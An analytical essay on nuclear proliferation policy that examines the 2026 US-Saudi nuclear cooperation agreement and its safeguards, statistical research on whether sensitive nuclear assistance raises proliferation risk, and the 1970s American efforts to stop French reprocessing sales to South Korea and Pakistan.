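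The letters may also cover a reported plan for a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without letting Saudi staff near the centrifuges. The published agreement contains no such terms, although it rules out sharing centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association doubts that a black box would keep the centrifuge technology out of Saudi hands. Information could leak during the joint study or through the Saudi nuclear regulator, and Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations between the two countries broke down.

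### Inspections at agreed sites

Saudi Arabia already has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Instead of the Additional Protocol, it has accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States, which IAEA inspectors would carry out. Saudi Arabia must list every site where it cooperates with the United States, describe what happens in each building, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. Inspectors can visit these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. Grossi, the agency's head, has called the arrangement "added layers of very stringent verification".

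The arrangement adds little outside those sites. Uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone would apparently be exempt, and inspectors would gain no new right to visit places the government had not declared. If a visit to a listed site leaves a question open, the two governments promise only to consult the agency about how to resolve it.

This is a serious gap, because the Additional Protocol is meant to cover undeclared sites. Syria's hidden reactor fuel was at such a site. The protocol could not have forced Assad to let inspectors in, but it would have given them the right to request access and made a refusal a breach. The bilateral agreement is better suited to catching a government that takes material from a plant inspectors already know about.

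Wright claimed that only two American nuclear partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. Menton replies that all have except Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection arrangement with the IAEA.

### Where the agreement stands in December 2026

Congress had 90 days of session to object. In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, then forced a vote in the Senate, calling the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). The Senate rejected their attempt 50 to 49 on 8 December, according to the Albanian news site 24 Orë (*Senati rrëzon me 50–49 përpjekjen për të bllokuar marrëveshjen bërthamore civile*, 2026). Even if they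 had won, the House would have had to agree, and both chambers would have needed two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

The agreement is due to take effect on 14 December, but only after the two governments exchange diplomatic notes confirming that they have met the requirements, according to WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). Trump could withhold the American note. The day after announcing the deal, he said it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. Saudi Arabia has long said that it will recognise Israel only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state, which Israeli leaders oppose.

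The IAEA's board must also approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work begins. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the next Congress could make the nuclear agreement difficult to carry out, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) by AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states. For example, it could attach conditions to export licences, as an earlier Congress did with the American agreement with China, though Trump could veto those too.

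### Keeping China and Russia out

The administration presents the agreement mainly as good business. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports, well-paid jobs, a closer strategic partnership and high standards of nonproliferation. Saudi Arabia has agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a term meant to favour American companies. Supporters add that China and Russia would take the contracts and ask for fewer assurances, leaving Washington with no say in the Saudi programme. They also object to critics treating a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, known as the gold standard, as normal practice. Only two of the 26 American agreements now in force, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, contain one.

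The argument about rivals is fairly strong for reactors, because Saudi Arabia had already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two. It is much weaker for enrichment, because there is no public evidence that China or Russia has offered it. Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so it would lose money if a customer made its own fuel, as would American companies.

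The commercial gains are also uncertain. The two governments can add non-American companies to the list of qualified suppliers if both agree. The Bush administration promised reactor sales when it negotiated its agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that deal was concluded in 2008.

### Matching Iran

Critics first point to Saudi leaders' statements about nuclear weapons. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Two foreign ministers later made similar remarks. In its proliferation assessment, the administration calls the crown prince's statements "concerning" but also cites repeated Saudi commitments to the Nonproliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association doesn't think those commitments are more credible than the threats to develop a bomb.

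Saudi Arabia's promise and its threat may both be sincere, because the threat is conditional. It could keep the promise for decades if Iran never builds a nuclear weapon, and break it within a few years if Iran does. But an enrichment plant would make the threat much easier to carry out, and there is a real chance that Iran will build a weapon. The United States has been at war with Iran for nine months, partly to destroy its nuclear programme, and has not found a way to end the war.

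The assessment also acknowledges that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls on nuclear and dual-use exports. This gap has received less attention than the crown prince's remarks, but Pakistan's history suggests that it matters. The Saudi government is bound by its promise not to pass technology on, but it would need working export controls to make its own companies and officials comply.

Other governments may ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement but can reopen the deal if a neighbour gets better terms. Iran has long refused restrictions that other states don't face, and Trump reportedly wants it to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iranian negotiators can now point out that Saudi Arabia might begin enriching after two years. Any precedent could spread quickly, because the administration hopes to reach 20 nuclear deals around the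 world, according to the Associated Press' *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

Some of the agreement's defenders used to share these worries. As a senator, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate's foreign relations committee, called for the gold standard in November 2025 and described the deal as "safe, transparent" a year later.

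The critics' strongest point seems to be the missing protocol, because the weaker inspections would apply from the start. Enrichment may never happen, and several later decisions could stop it.

### The suppliers' rule of 2011

The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, after inspectors and intelligence agencies uncovered several secret nuclear plants. The United States led the roughly decade-long campaign for the change, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). Members should now authorise such exports only if the recipient has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

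The one exception is that, "pending this", a recipient may instead implement "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system of accounting and control, with the approval of the agency's board. This suits Argentina and Brazil, which have such a system.

The Arms Control Association argues that Washington is undercutting a rule it championed. The administration's published assessment does not discuss the rule, so its defence is unknown. The administration could argue that the IAEA will carry out the bilateral agreement, that its board must approve the agreement, and that the guidelines give a regional system only as an example. But the word "pending" in the guidelines implies that the country will adopt the protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to do. A bilateral agreement limited to certain sites also looks like a poor substitute for a regional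 system that covers two countries' nuclear material.

The rule applies when a government authorises an export, and the United States has not authorised any export of enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, so signing the agreement did not break the rule. Sending the technology without an Additional Protocol probably would, although no one could punish Washington for ignoring the guidelines. The agreement may weaken the rule before any export takes place, if other suppliers conclude from it that the United States no longer takes the rule seriously.

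### A test for the strategic theory

Suppliers do not always deliver the nuclear assistance they agree to provide. France never delivered the reprocessing plant it had agreed to supply to Pakistan, and the Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb it had promised China. As of December 2026, the United States has given Saudi Arabia no enrichment technology, and the Arms Control Association says the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state without nuclear weapons. The United States should therefore not be added to Kroenig's list of suppliers.

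The reactors would not change the list either, because they are civil nuclear cooperation, which his theory is not meant to explain. Whether such cooperation makes weapons more likely is a separate, statistical question. For now, the agreement is civil cooperation with an option for sensitive assistance.

The option still fits the theory poorly. In the supplier's inequality, the United States would lose a lot of freedom of action (*f*) if Saudi Arabia got the bomb. It would gain little from the harm a Saudi bomb would do to Iran (*h*), since it can fight Iran itself. Such a supplier should refuse, or at least make sure its help barely raises the recipient's chance of getting a weapon (*p*). The long study, the ban on sharing centrifuge designs and the reported black box all fit this, but the inspections do not, because a supplier that feared a Saudi bomb would want inspectors to be able to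 look everywhere.

Gheorghe's market theory explains the inspection terms better. A seller has a reason to stop demanding the Additional Protocol for a reactor if it has four foreign rivals and can't rely on any of them to demand it. Competition explains the enrichment option less well, because no rival is known to have offered it. Saudi Arabia had held out for that option for over a decade, and Trump may have wanted an agreement more than earlier presidents did.

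If the United States later supplied an enrichment plant or its key parts, that would be a clear counterexample. A black-box plant would be harder to classify, because the Saudis would have it on their territory but would not know how to build another. It should probably count, because Kroenig's definition covers whole plants and makes no exception for those that foreigners run. If the agreement takes effect on schedule, the joint study will last until about the end of 2028, so Trump's successor will probably make the decision.

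## What the statistics show about nuclear assistance

The Saudi agreement fits Kroenig's strategic theory poorly, but the theory is about what makes assistance more likely, so one exception doesn't refute it. In 2009 he published two statistical studies covering every case he could confirm. One was about which states supply sensitive nuclear assistance, and the other was about whether the recipients became more likely to get the bomb.

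### Which states become suppliers

For the supplier study, Kroenig compared pairs of states year by year from 1951 to 2000. Each pair had one state that could have given sensitive nuclear help and one that could have received it. In almost all cases the potential supplier gave no such help, and Kroenig looked for what distinguished the few in which it did.

The results were consistent with all three conditions in Kroenig's theory: relative power, a common enemy and independence from a superpower. Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply nuclear assistance, according to Good Authority. Kroenig concludes that the supplier's strategic position matters most and that the data do not support economic explanations.

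These results rest on only 14 supplier-recipient pairs in Kroenig's list of cases, and France, China and Pakistan account for 11 of them. Almost anything that set those three countries apart from other capable states will therefore look like a cause of assistance. For example, all three were outside the treaty when they supplied the help, but China stayed out partly because it thought the treaty unjust, and it might have helped Pakistan even as a member. The treaty result could mean that membership restrains suppliers, or that states wanting to keep their options open refuse to join.

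The result on money is weaker than it sounds, because the study covers so few transfers that it could easily miss a moderately strong economic motive. It would also miss the private gain that Wellerstein suspects in Pakistan's case. The data exclude the deal that money explains best, North Korea's reactor in Syria, because reactors do not count as sensitive assistance and most of the work came after 2000. It is still hard to argue that poverty alone turns states into suppliers, since the suppliers in the study include France and Germany, which were both rich.

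### From a coefficient to a percentage

Kroenig's second study covers 156 countries between 1945 and 2000, with 5,901 observations, each of one country in one year. He counts a state as acquiring nuclear weapons when it first explodes a device or, if it does not test, when it first assembles a weapon it could deliver. For assistance, he records only whether the state has received any sensitive help by that year.

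He then estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance that a state without the bomb will get it in a given year. His method, a Cox proportional-hazards model, treats each state's hazard as a baseline multiplied by the effects of its characteristics:

**hazard = baseline × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)**

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as having received help (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each *b* is a coefficient that measures how much the characteristic matters. If two states are alike except that one has had help, dividing its hazard by the other's cancels everything except e^b, where *b* is the coefficient for help. This is the hazard ratio.

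Kroenig finds a coefficient of 2.093 for assistance. Since e^2.093 is about 8.11, a state that has received assistance is about 8.1 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar state that has not, an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes, the coefficient is 1.478, which gives a ratio of about 4.38, or an increase of 338 per cent.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Increase in yearly risk | 95% range for the ratio |
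|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no other factors considered | 3.323 | 27.7 | about 2,670% | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, other factors considered | 2.093 | 8.1 | 711% | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only states with weapons programmes | 1.478 | 4.4 | 338% | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched observations | 2.552 | 12.8 | about 1,180% | 1.7 to 96 |

The ranges in the last column follow from the standard errors Kroenig published, and they are very wide. In the main comparison, the data are consistent with help multiplying the risk by anything from 2 to 28.

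The gap falls from 27.7 in the first row to 8.1 in the second, which is still large, once Kroenig accounts for industrial capacity, rivalries, income, alliances, type of government and trade. States that received help were already better placed to build a bomb and had more reason to want one. In about 75 per cent of the observations of recipients, the country had a substantial industrial base, meaning that it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity, compared with 23 per cent for other states. Recipients were also nearly three times as likely to have a long-standing rival.

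The last row comes from a second method of handling the same problem. Kroenig matched each observation of a state that had received help with the most similar observation of one that had not, and discarded the rest. This left 280 observations from 48 countries, in which the two groups had almost the same industrial capacity and about the same number of rivals. He describes the result as an increase of more than 1,200 per cent, slightly more than his published coefficient gives.

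All these percentages describe changes to a very small risk. A state with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the bomb in any year has about a 2 per cent chance over 20 years. If help multiplies the yearly risk by 8.1, the 20-year chance rises to about 15 per cent, so the state would still probably not get the bomb.

### Three successes

Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied. Only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance, and the whole result depends on these three.

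Kroenig checked this himself, and the result held when he removed any one of the three countries. When he removed any two, the effect of assistance was no longer statistically significant. He calls this "not terribly surprising", because only one successful recipient is then left. Reinterpreting two cases could therefore undo the finding. Another warning sign is that his main model estimates nine coefficients from at most nine acquisitions, when a common rule of thumb is about ten events (here, acquisitions) per coefficient.

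With so few events, the way individual countries are classified has a large effect on the results. If American cooperation with Britain during the Second World War counted as sensitive assistance, four of the nine would have had help instead of three. This would probably strengthen Kroenig's finding about recipients, but it would damage his theory of suppliers. He counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974 because of a reprocessing plant that France never finished. If he counted only from the Chinese help of the early 1980s, the time between assistance and a Pakistani bomb would be much shorter.

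Missing cases are probably a bigger concern. Kroenig argues that secret transfers generally become known within a few years, so his data should be nearly complete. But the details of Khan's first sale to Iran, in 1987, took about 16 years to emerge. Help for a programme that failed is also less likely to come out than help for one that succeeded, because historians write less about failed programmes. If the data leave out some of these failures, they exaggerate the effect of assistance.

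### Did suppliers pick likely winners?

Suppliers choose whom to help. If they prefer states that would probably have succeeded anyway, those states will do better than others even if the help is worthless. There are signs that suppliers do have this preference. French officials had some confidence in Israeli scientists before France agreed to build Dimona, and China gave Pakistan its most important help when Pakistan already had a working enrichment programme.

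Matching does not solve this problem, because Kroenig can match states only on what he can measure. He has figures for income and steel production but not for the ability of a country's physicists or the determination of its leaders.

The comparison among the 18 states with weapons programmes partly answers the objection, since all of them wanted the bomb enough to work on it. The hazard ratio falls from 8.1 to 4.4, as one would expect if part of the larger figure arises because states that want nuclear weapons look for help. The remaining effect is large, but its range extends almost down to 1, which would mean no effect.

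Nine of the twelve states on Kroenig's list had no bomb by 2000, which is better evidence that suppliers did not choose recipients for their chances of success. Some of the nine, like Japan, were not trying to build one, and Libya, which was trying, could not use most of what it bought. A seller who wants money has no particular reason to care whether the customer succeeds, and even strategic suppliers chose states mainly because of who the recipients' enemies were.

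The statistics are also harder to interpret when a donor opposes proliferation but gives technical help anyway. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model of why a government might do this. In the model, help brings the recipient closer to a bomb, but it also shows the donor how good the recipient's scientists are, which helps the donor judge what else to offer in return for restraint. This information is sometimes worth the risk. If governments behave this way, a recipient's skill affects what it receives later, and a variable that records only whether a country ever received help will mix up the effects of skill and assistance.

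### Reactors, training and the bomb

Most nuclear cooperation is civil, and researchers disagree more sharply about its effects. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used his collection of more than 2,000 civil agreements to argue that peaceful help also spreads nuclear weapons. States that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced a security threat. He found this even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

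Fuhrmann argues that civil cooperation gives a country trained people and equipment, which make a weapons programme cheaper. A government that would not have built a programme from scratch may then be tempted to start one in a crisis. Fuhrmann supports the statistics with short studies of India and Pakistan.

Kroenig, by contrast, found that states that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that the Nonproliferation Treaty's bargain, in which countries give up the bomb in return for help with peaceful technology, may be working. He was also one of four critics who answered Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

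Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements, while Kroenig recorded only whether a state had ever received help with a reactor. The direction of cause in Fuhrmann's data is uncertain, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, as China did in 1955.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) compares countries with and without power reactors between 1954 and 2000. In a given year, 0.51 per cent of countries with a reactor operating or under construction started a weapons programme, against 0.20 per cent of other countries. But countries with an operating reactor started programmes at a lower rate than countries without one, 0.17 against 0.25 per cent.

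These percentages amount to about 15 new weapons programmes. About four began in countries that were building or running power reactors, and only one of those countries, Argentina, already had a reactor operating. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. After allowing for income and industrial capacity, Miller found that the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with an energy programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity was associated with odds 7.24 times as high.

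Energy programmes did not clearly help countries that sought the bomb to get it, either. Of the nine countries that sought it while they had an energy programme, four succeeded (44 per cent), compared with three of the eight that had none (about 38 per cent). Counting North Korea among the countries with an energy programme changes these rates to 50 and about 29 per cent. Miller concedes that his tests might miss a real effect because weapons programmes and reactors are both rare, but he points out that most of his estimates are small and negative, whereas they would be positive if reactors made proliferation more likely, as is commonly feared.

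He gives a political explanation, which is that a power programme makes a country easier to watch and gives other governments something to cut off. He found that American intelligence underestimated weapons programmes in about 15 per cent of its assessments of countries with power reactors, compared with about 52 per cent for countries without them. States seeking the bomb were also more than three times as likely to be under American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands in 1977, most of them said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

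The evidence on detection is weaker than it first appears. Intelligence agencies overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors about 48 per cent of the time, so they were more alarmed about these countries but not much more accurate. The evidence also comes only from documents that the American government has chosen to declassify.

Other research supports each side. Miller cites a 2014 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in which Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving IAEA technical help on the fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. By contrast, *Supply to Deny* argues that research on the dangers of assistance has overshadowed how suppliers have used it to strengthen nonproliferation.

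Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor, so they had the training and contacts but not the dependence on foreign fuel that restrained Taiwan. The Saudi agreement would create that dependence, since the planned reactors will need imported fuel unless Saudi Arabia enriches its own. On Miller's evidence, the reactors should add little risk, but an enrichment plant would remove one of the main restraints he describes.

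### Drawings without people

Critics of the statistics also argue that a transfer may carry little tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and stored in a document or computer file. The blueprints that Soviet spies stole from the United States contained only explicit knowledge.

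Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, reviewed the technical progress of the Khan network's customers, Iran, North Korea and Libya, and concluded that none had significantly shortened its programme, because they lacked tacit knowledge. He therefore advised governments to concentrate on the supplier at the centre of the network, whose knowledge customers would find hard to replace, and to combine rewards with credible threats.

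Montgomery's later chapter *Stop Helping Me* goes further and discusses cases in which assistance impedes a nuclear programme. This could happen in at least two ways. A country may organise its programme around equipment that fails to arrive, as China did with the Soviet plants that stopped for lack of parts in 1960. Or it may spend years trying to copy a foreign machine when a simpler one of its own would have worked sooner, as may have happened in Iran.

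Kroenig answers that good assistance includes tacit knowledge, and the three successful recipients did all have foreign experts working alongside their own people, at least for a time. Libya and Iran got much less of this hands-on help, so Montgomery and Kroenig were largely describing different kinds of assistance.

The statistical model does not capture this difference, because it multiplies the risk by the same 8.1 for every recipient, whatever the supplier sent and however well prepared the recipient was. Three successes are too few to estimate the effects separately. But Kroenig's own figures suggest that Montgomery is right to emphasise the recipient's abilities. A substantial industrial base multiplies the yearly risk by about 31, nearly four times as much as assistance does.

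Events since 2005 support Montgomery's argument about speed more than his argument about the final outcome. Iran and North Korea were slow to learn to enrich uranium, but both eventually succeeded. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay a determined state that has some engineers of its own, and to stop one that has very few.

It is still hard to say how long the delay lasts. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, examines how essential tacit knowledge is to the spread of nuclear weapons and treats it as a subject that analysts seldom discuss. More recent work, such as Baxter's *Tacit Knowledge Networks and Nuclear Energy Aspirants* (2026), relies on case studies, which, unlike national statistics, can follow the training of individual engineers.

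### Countries that could have managed alone

Kemp's research on centrifuges raises almost the opposite objection. If nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, assistance affects when a state gets the bomb, and perhaps how much it spends, but not whether it can get one. Some of the states that succeeded with help would have succeeded without it. As Miller notes in discussing Kemp's work, most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected, so refusing to supply the technology may not give other governments much warning.

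This objection affects only one of the three cases behind Kroenig's result. Israel made its bomb from plutonium, and China's plant at Lanzhou used an older enrichment method that needed an enormous factory. Neither country could have followed Kemp's cheaper route when it started its program. Only Pakistan used centrifuges, and it also received a weapon design, a form of help that Kemp's argument does not address.

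Kemp's work is more relevant to forecasts. A government today that wants highly enriched uranium and has competent engineers would probably choose centrifuges, and published information about them is much better than it was in the 1970s. For such a country, a figure based on China in the 1950s and Israel in the 1960s probably exaggerates how much a foreign supplier adds. The help would still save time, which may matter most to a government that expects an attack or sanctions.

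### More than thirty predictors

The final difficulty, which affects the whole field, is that researchers have published more than 30 supposedly significant predictors of nuclear proliferation to explain the decisions of perhaps two dozen countries. With so many predictors and so few cases, some will appear to matter by chance. The political scientist Mark Bell examined the published predictors in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that many of them predict poorly. A variable can fit the cases a researcher already has but be little help in predicting what other countries will do.

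Sensitive assistance has better support than most of these variables because historians can trace how the help worked at sites such as Dimona and Lanzhou. This is reason to accept that help made a real difference in some cases, but not that it multiplies the risk by eight.

North Korea is the only state to have acquired the bomb since Kroenig's data end in 2000. He lists it as a recipient of Pakistani help from 1997, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. Pakistan's centrifuges had little to do with that first bomb, although a statistical study would count it as a success for assistance. The device used plutonium rather than the enriched uranium that centrifuges produce, and inspectors had concluded in 1992 that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

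## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A yes-or-no record of assistance can hide a lot. For example, it can count North Korea's plutonium bomb as a success for Pakistani centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The table below compares eight transfers in more detail. It leaves out the American agreement with Saudi Arabia because no sensitive technology has been transferred.

| Supplier | Recipient | What moved | Likely motive | Who authorised it | How it came to light | Did a weapon follow? |
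|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China | Most of an enrichment plant, training, lectures on weapon design | Political support for Khrushchev | Top leaders | Details from memoirs and archives, decades later | Yes, 1964 |
| France | Israel | Reactor, reprocessing plant, training, perhaps a weapon design | Hostility to Nasser, guilt over Suez, payment | Ministers; companies carried on after de Gaulle's order to stop | A contractor's employee told the American embassy in 1960 | Yes, 1967 |
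| Urenco's Dutch contractor (theft) | Pakistan | Centrifuge designs, names of parts suppliers | None | Nobody | A colleague's warnings; Dutch inquiry in 1979 | Yes, by about 1990 |
| China | Pakistan | Weapon design, weapons-grade uranium, help with enrichment | Shared enemy (India), centrifuge know-how in return | Probably top leaders | American intelligence, papers found in Libya, Khan's own account | Yes, by about 1990 |
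| Khan network | Iran | Drawings, used centrifuges | Money | Khan; one army chief in favour, civilian leaders against | Suspicions in the early 1990s, details from about 2003 | No |
| Khan network | Libya | Centrifuges, parts, weapon design | Money | Probably Khan alone | Informants, then a ship seizure in 2003 | No |
| Pakistan, through Khan | North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges, coaching | Missile technology, payments to officers | Khan; senior officers very probably knew | Intelligence reports, then Musharraf's account | Yes, 2006, but from plutonium |
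| North Korea | Syria | Help with a plutonium-producing reactor | Money | Presumably top leaders | Israeli agents copied photographs in 2007 | No |

The Soviet Union, France and China helped mainly for political reasons, and their recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan, respectively) all got the bomb. The sales to Iran, Libya and Syria were mainly for money, and none has led to a bomb. A supplier with a political motive has more reason to make sure its help works. But the first three recipients also had much better scientists than Libya, and Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before anyone could find out whether North Korea's help had worked.

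Most of the early warnings about these transfers came from people close to the work or from spies, and none of the transfers came to light through routine inspections. Inspectors were much better at confirming a transfer once somebody had told them where to look.

### How often recipients became suppliers

Two of the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list later gave sensitive assistance to others. By Kroenig's dates, China first received help in 1958 and first supplied it in 1981, 23 years later. Pakistan first received help in 1974 and first supplied it in 1987, 13 years later. North Korea is a third case if reactors count as sensitive assistance. It received Pakistani help from 1997 and may have been helping Syria from 2001, four years later.

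These gaps depend heavily on the starting date. For Pakistan, 1974 refers to the French reprocessing plant that it never got. The gap is six years counting from China's help in 1981, and about eleven from Khan's departure from the Netherlands. Khan was also ready to sell before 1987. He approached Libya in January 1984, but Libya turned him down.

A recipient that becomes a supplier doesn't necessarily pass on what it received. China gave Pakistan a bomb design that Chinese scientists had developed after the Soviets left, and North Korea helped Syria with a reactor like its own, not with Pakistani centrifuges. Only Pakistan clearly passed on technology it had obtained from others. The centrifuges it sold were based on stolen European designs, and the weapon design that reached Libya was Chinese. On a strict definition of onward transfer, the count is one in twelve.

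Two in twelve is 17 per cent, but some recipients had far longer than others to become suppliers. Israel had 41 years between its first help and the end of Kroenig's data in 2000, while Libya and North Korea had three. It is better to add up the years that each recipient went without supplying anyone, which come to about 232:

**2 new suppliers ÷ 232 recipient-years ≈ 0.9 per cent a year**

At that rate, a recipient has about a 16 per cent chance of becoming a supplier within 20 years. Extending the count to 2001, so that it includes North Korea's help to Syria, raises the yearly rate to about 1.2 per cent.

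Two cases can support only a very rough estimate. Even if every recipient had the same chance each year of becoming a supplier, the 95 per cent range for that annual chance would be about 0.1 to 3.1 per cent, or 2 to 46 per cent over 20 years. The average of China's and Pakistan's gaps, 18 years, is also not a good guide to how long recipients usually wait before supplying others, because the other ten had supplied nobody by 2000 and some of them probably never will.

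Secrecy probably makes the rate look lower than it was. Several recipients signed open contracts for reprocessing plants, so the list of recipients is likely to be fairly complete, but China, Pakistan and North Korea all supplied others in secret. Someone counting only confirmed cases in 2000 would probably have missed Pakistan's sales and so found half as many new suppliers. Israel may be another gap, because Kroenig does not count its long-suspected nuclear dealings with South Africa. There may also be secret recipients who never supplied anyone. Including them would lower the rate, but they would have to be quite numerous to offset the missing suppliers.

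### Why most recipients supplied nobody

Many of the recipients had little to pass on. Kroenig describes the help to Iraq and Taiwan as slight. He lists Egypt because of French help in 1980, but also writes that the Soviet Union and China had refused to help it and that its programme remained rudimentary. Algeria and Libya never had a plant producing weapons material. Without these five countries, the rate rises to about 1.4 per cent a year, and two of the remaining seven became suppliers, or three if North Korea is included.

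A working plant seems to matter more than a finished bomb for whether a state becomes a nuclear supplier. By Kroenig's dates, Pakistan started supplying Iran in 1987 and assembled its first weapon in 1990.

Kroenig expects dependence on a superpower to discourage exports, and this is probably the best explanation for Japan's restraint. Japan had the technology but relied on the United States for its defence. The same applies to Taiwan, which also had less to offer, and to some extent to Israel.

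Israel also had reason to hold back because it wanted to remain the only nuclear-armed state in its region. It bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, so it was very unlikely to share the technology with its neighbours. But wanting a regional monopoly doesn't explain why a state would refuse a customer on another continent.

None of these reasons fits Iran well. It has been able to enrich uranium since at least 2007, it has no superpower protecting it, and it shares enemies with several other governments. Kroenig's theory predicts some exports under these conditions, but there is no public evidence that Iran has supplied enrichment technology to anyone. It may have needed all its centrifuges itself. Foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors have also watched Iran more closely than anyone watched Khan's exports.

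### The French sales that fell through

France supplied five of the twelve recipients: Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt. It would also have supplied South Korea, and given Pakistan a complete reprocessing plant, if the United States had not objected. The seller in both cases was SGN, the French company that had worked on Israel's programme.

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. American officials had intelligence reports of the French sale to South Korea, but the embassy in Paris got its first confirmation in November 1974, when a French diplomat said that France was negotiating with both South Korea and Pakistan (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). SGN signed the South Korean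 contract in April 1975.

The United States and Canada both had something South Korea wanted. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff* describes a plan to warn the South Koreans that they might lose an American loan for their second power reactor. Canada would sell its own reactors only if South Korea canceled the French plant.

South Korea resisted for months. In September 1975 its acting foreign minister refused to cancel the plant, saying that Japan was doing the same thing. The next month, its ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make material for weapons. The American deputy secretary of state replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs, and the ambassador conceded that this was "devastating". Some American officials thought there was "an element of bluff" in South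 Korea's position, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

Goldschmidt, by then France's representative on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". He said France would not object to cancelling the sale if the company got its costs back.

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington, but he faced opposition from the French Atomic Energy Commission and from the Gaullists, led by his prime minister, Jacques Chirac. Giscard preferred the customers to cancel, because the French government would then owe French industry no compensation and his opponents could not accuse him of giving in to American pressure (Sarkar 2019, *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*). He took the same position on Taiwan.

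Scholars disagree about why South Korea finally gave up the plant. Burr emphasises American diplomacy in Seoul. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that South Korea gave up once it became clear that France would not deliver. In December 1975 SGN told a South Korean official that Giscard was delaying approval because he doubted the plant's purpose was purely peaceful, and South Korea cancelled the contract the next month. The timing supports Choi and Lee, but Giscard might well have approved the plant if the Americans had not objected.

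Washington also offered France a reward. In May 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, recommended letting France buy an advanced American computer for its nuclear weapons programme. He told President Ford that this could make the French more cooperative on nuclear exports. The United States was therefore prepared to help France improve its arsenal, partly to prevent French exports that would help other countries build nuclear weapons. Sarkar does not attribute all American help to the French programme to this motive, because relations between the two countries were improving anyway.

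The sale to Pakistan took longer to stop. In March 1976 the French foreign minister told Kissinger that he saw "no reasons not to sign" the agreements, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). Dawn reported that in May Giscard defended the sale on American television, saying it had "all possible guarantees" against military use.

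Chirac resigned in August, which gave Giscard more control. That December, France decided to stop selling reprocessing plants and promised to guarantee fuel for countries that bought its reactors. But the decision apparently did not cover the contract with Pakistan, according to the Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976). When France withdrew from that contract in 1978, it refused to announce the cancellation for fear of controversy at home, according to the Wilson Center's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978).

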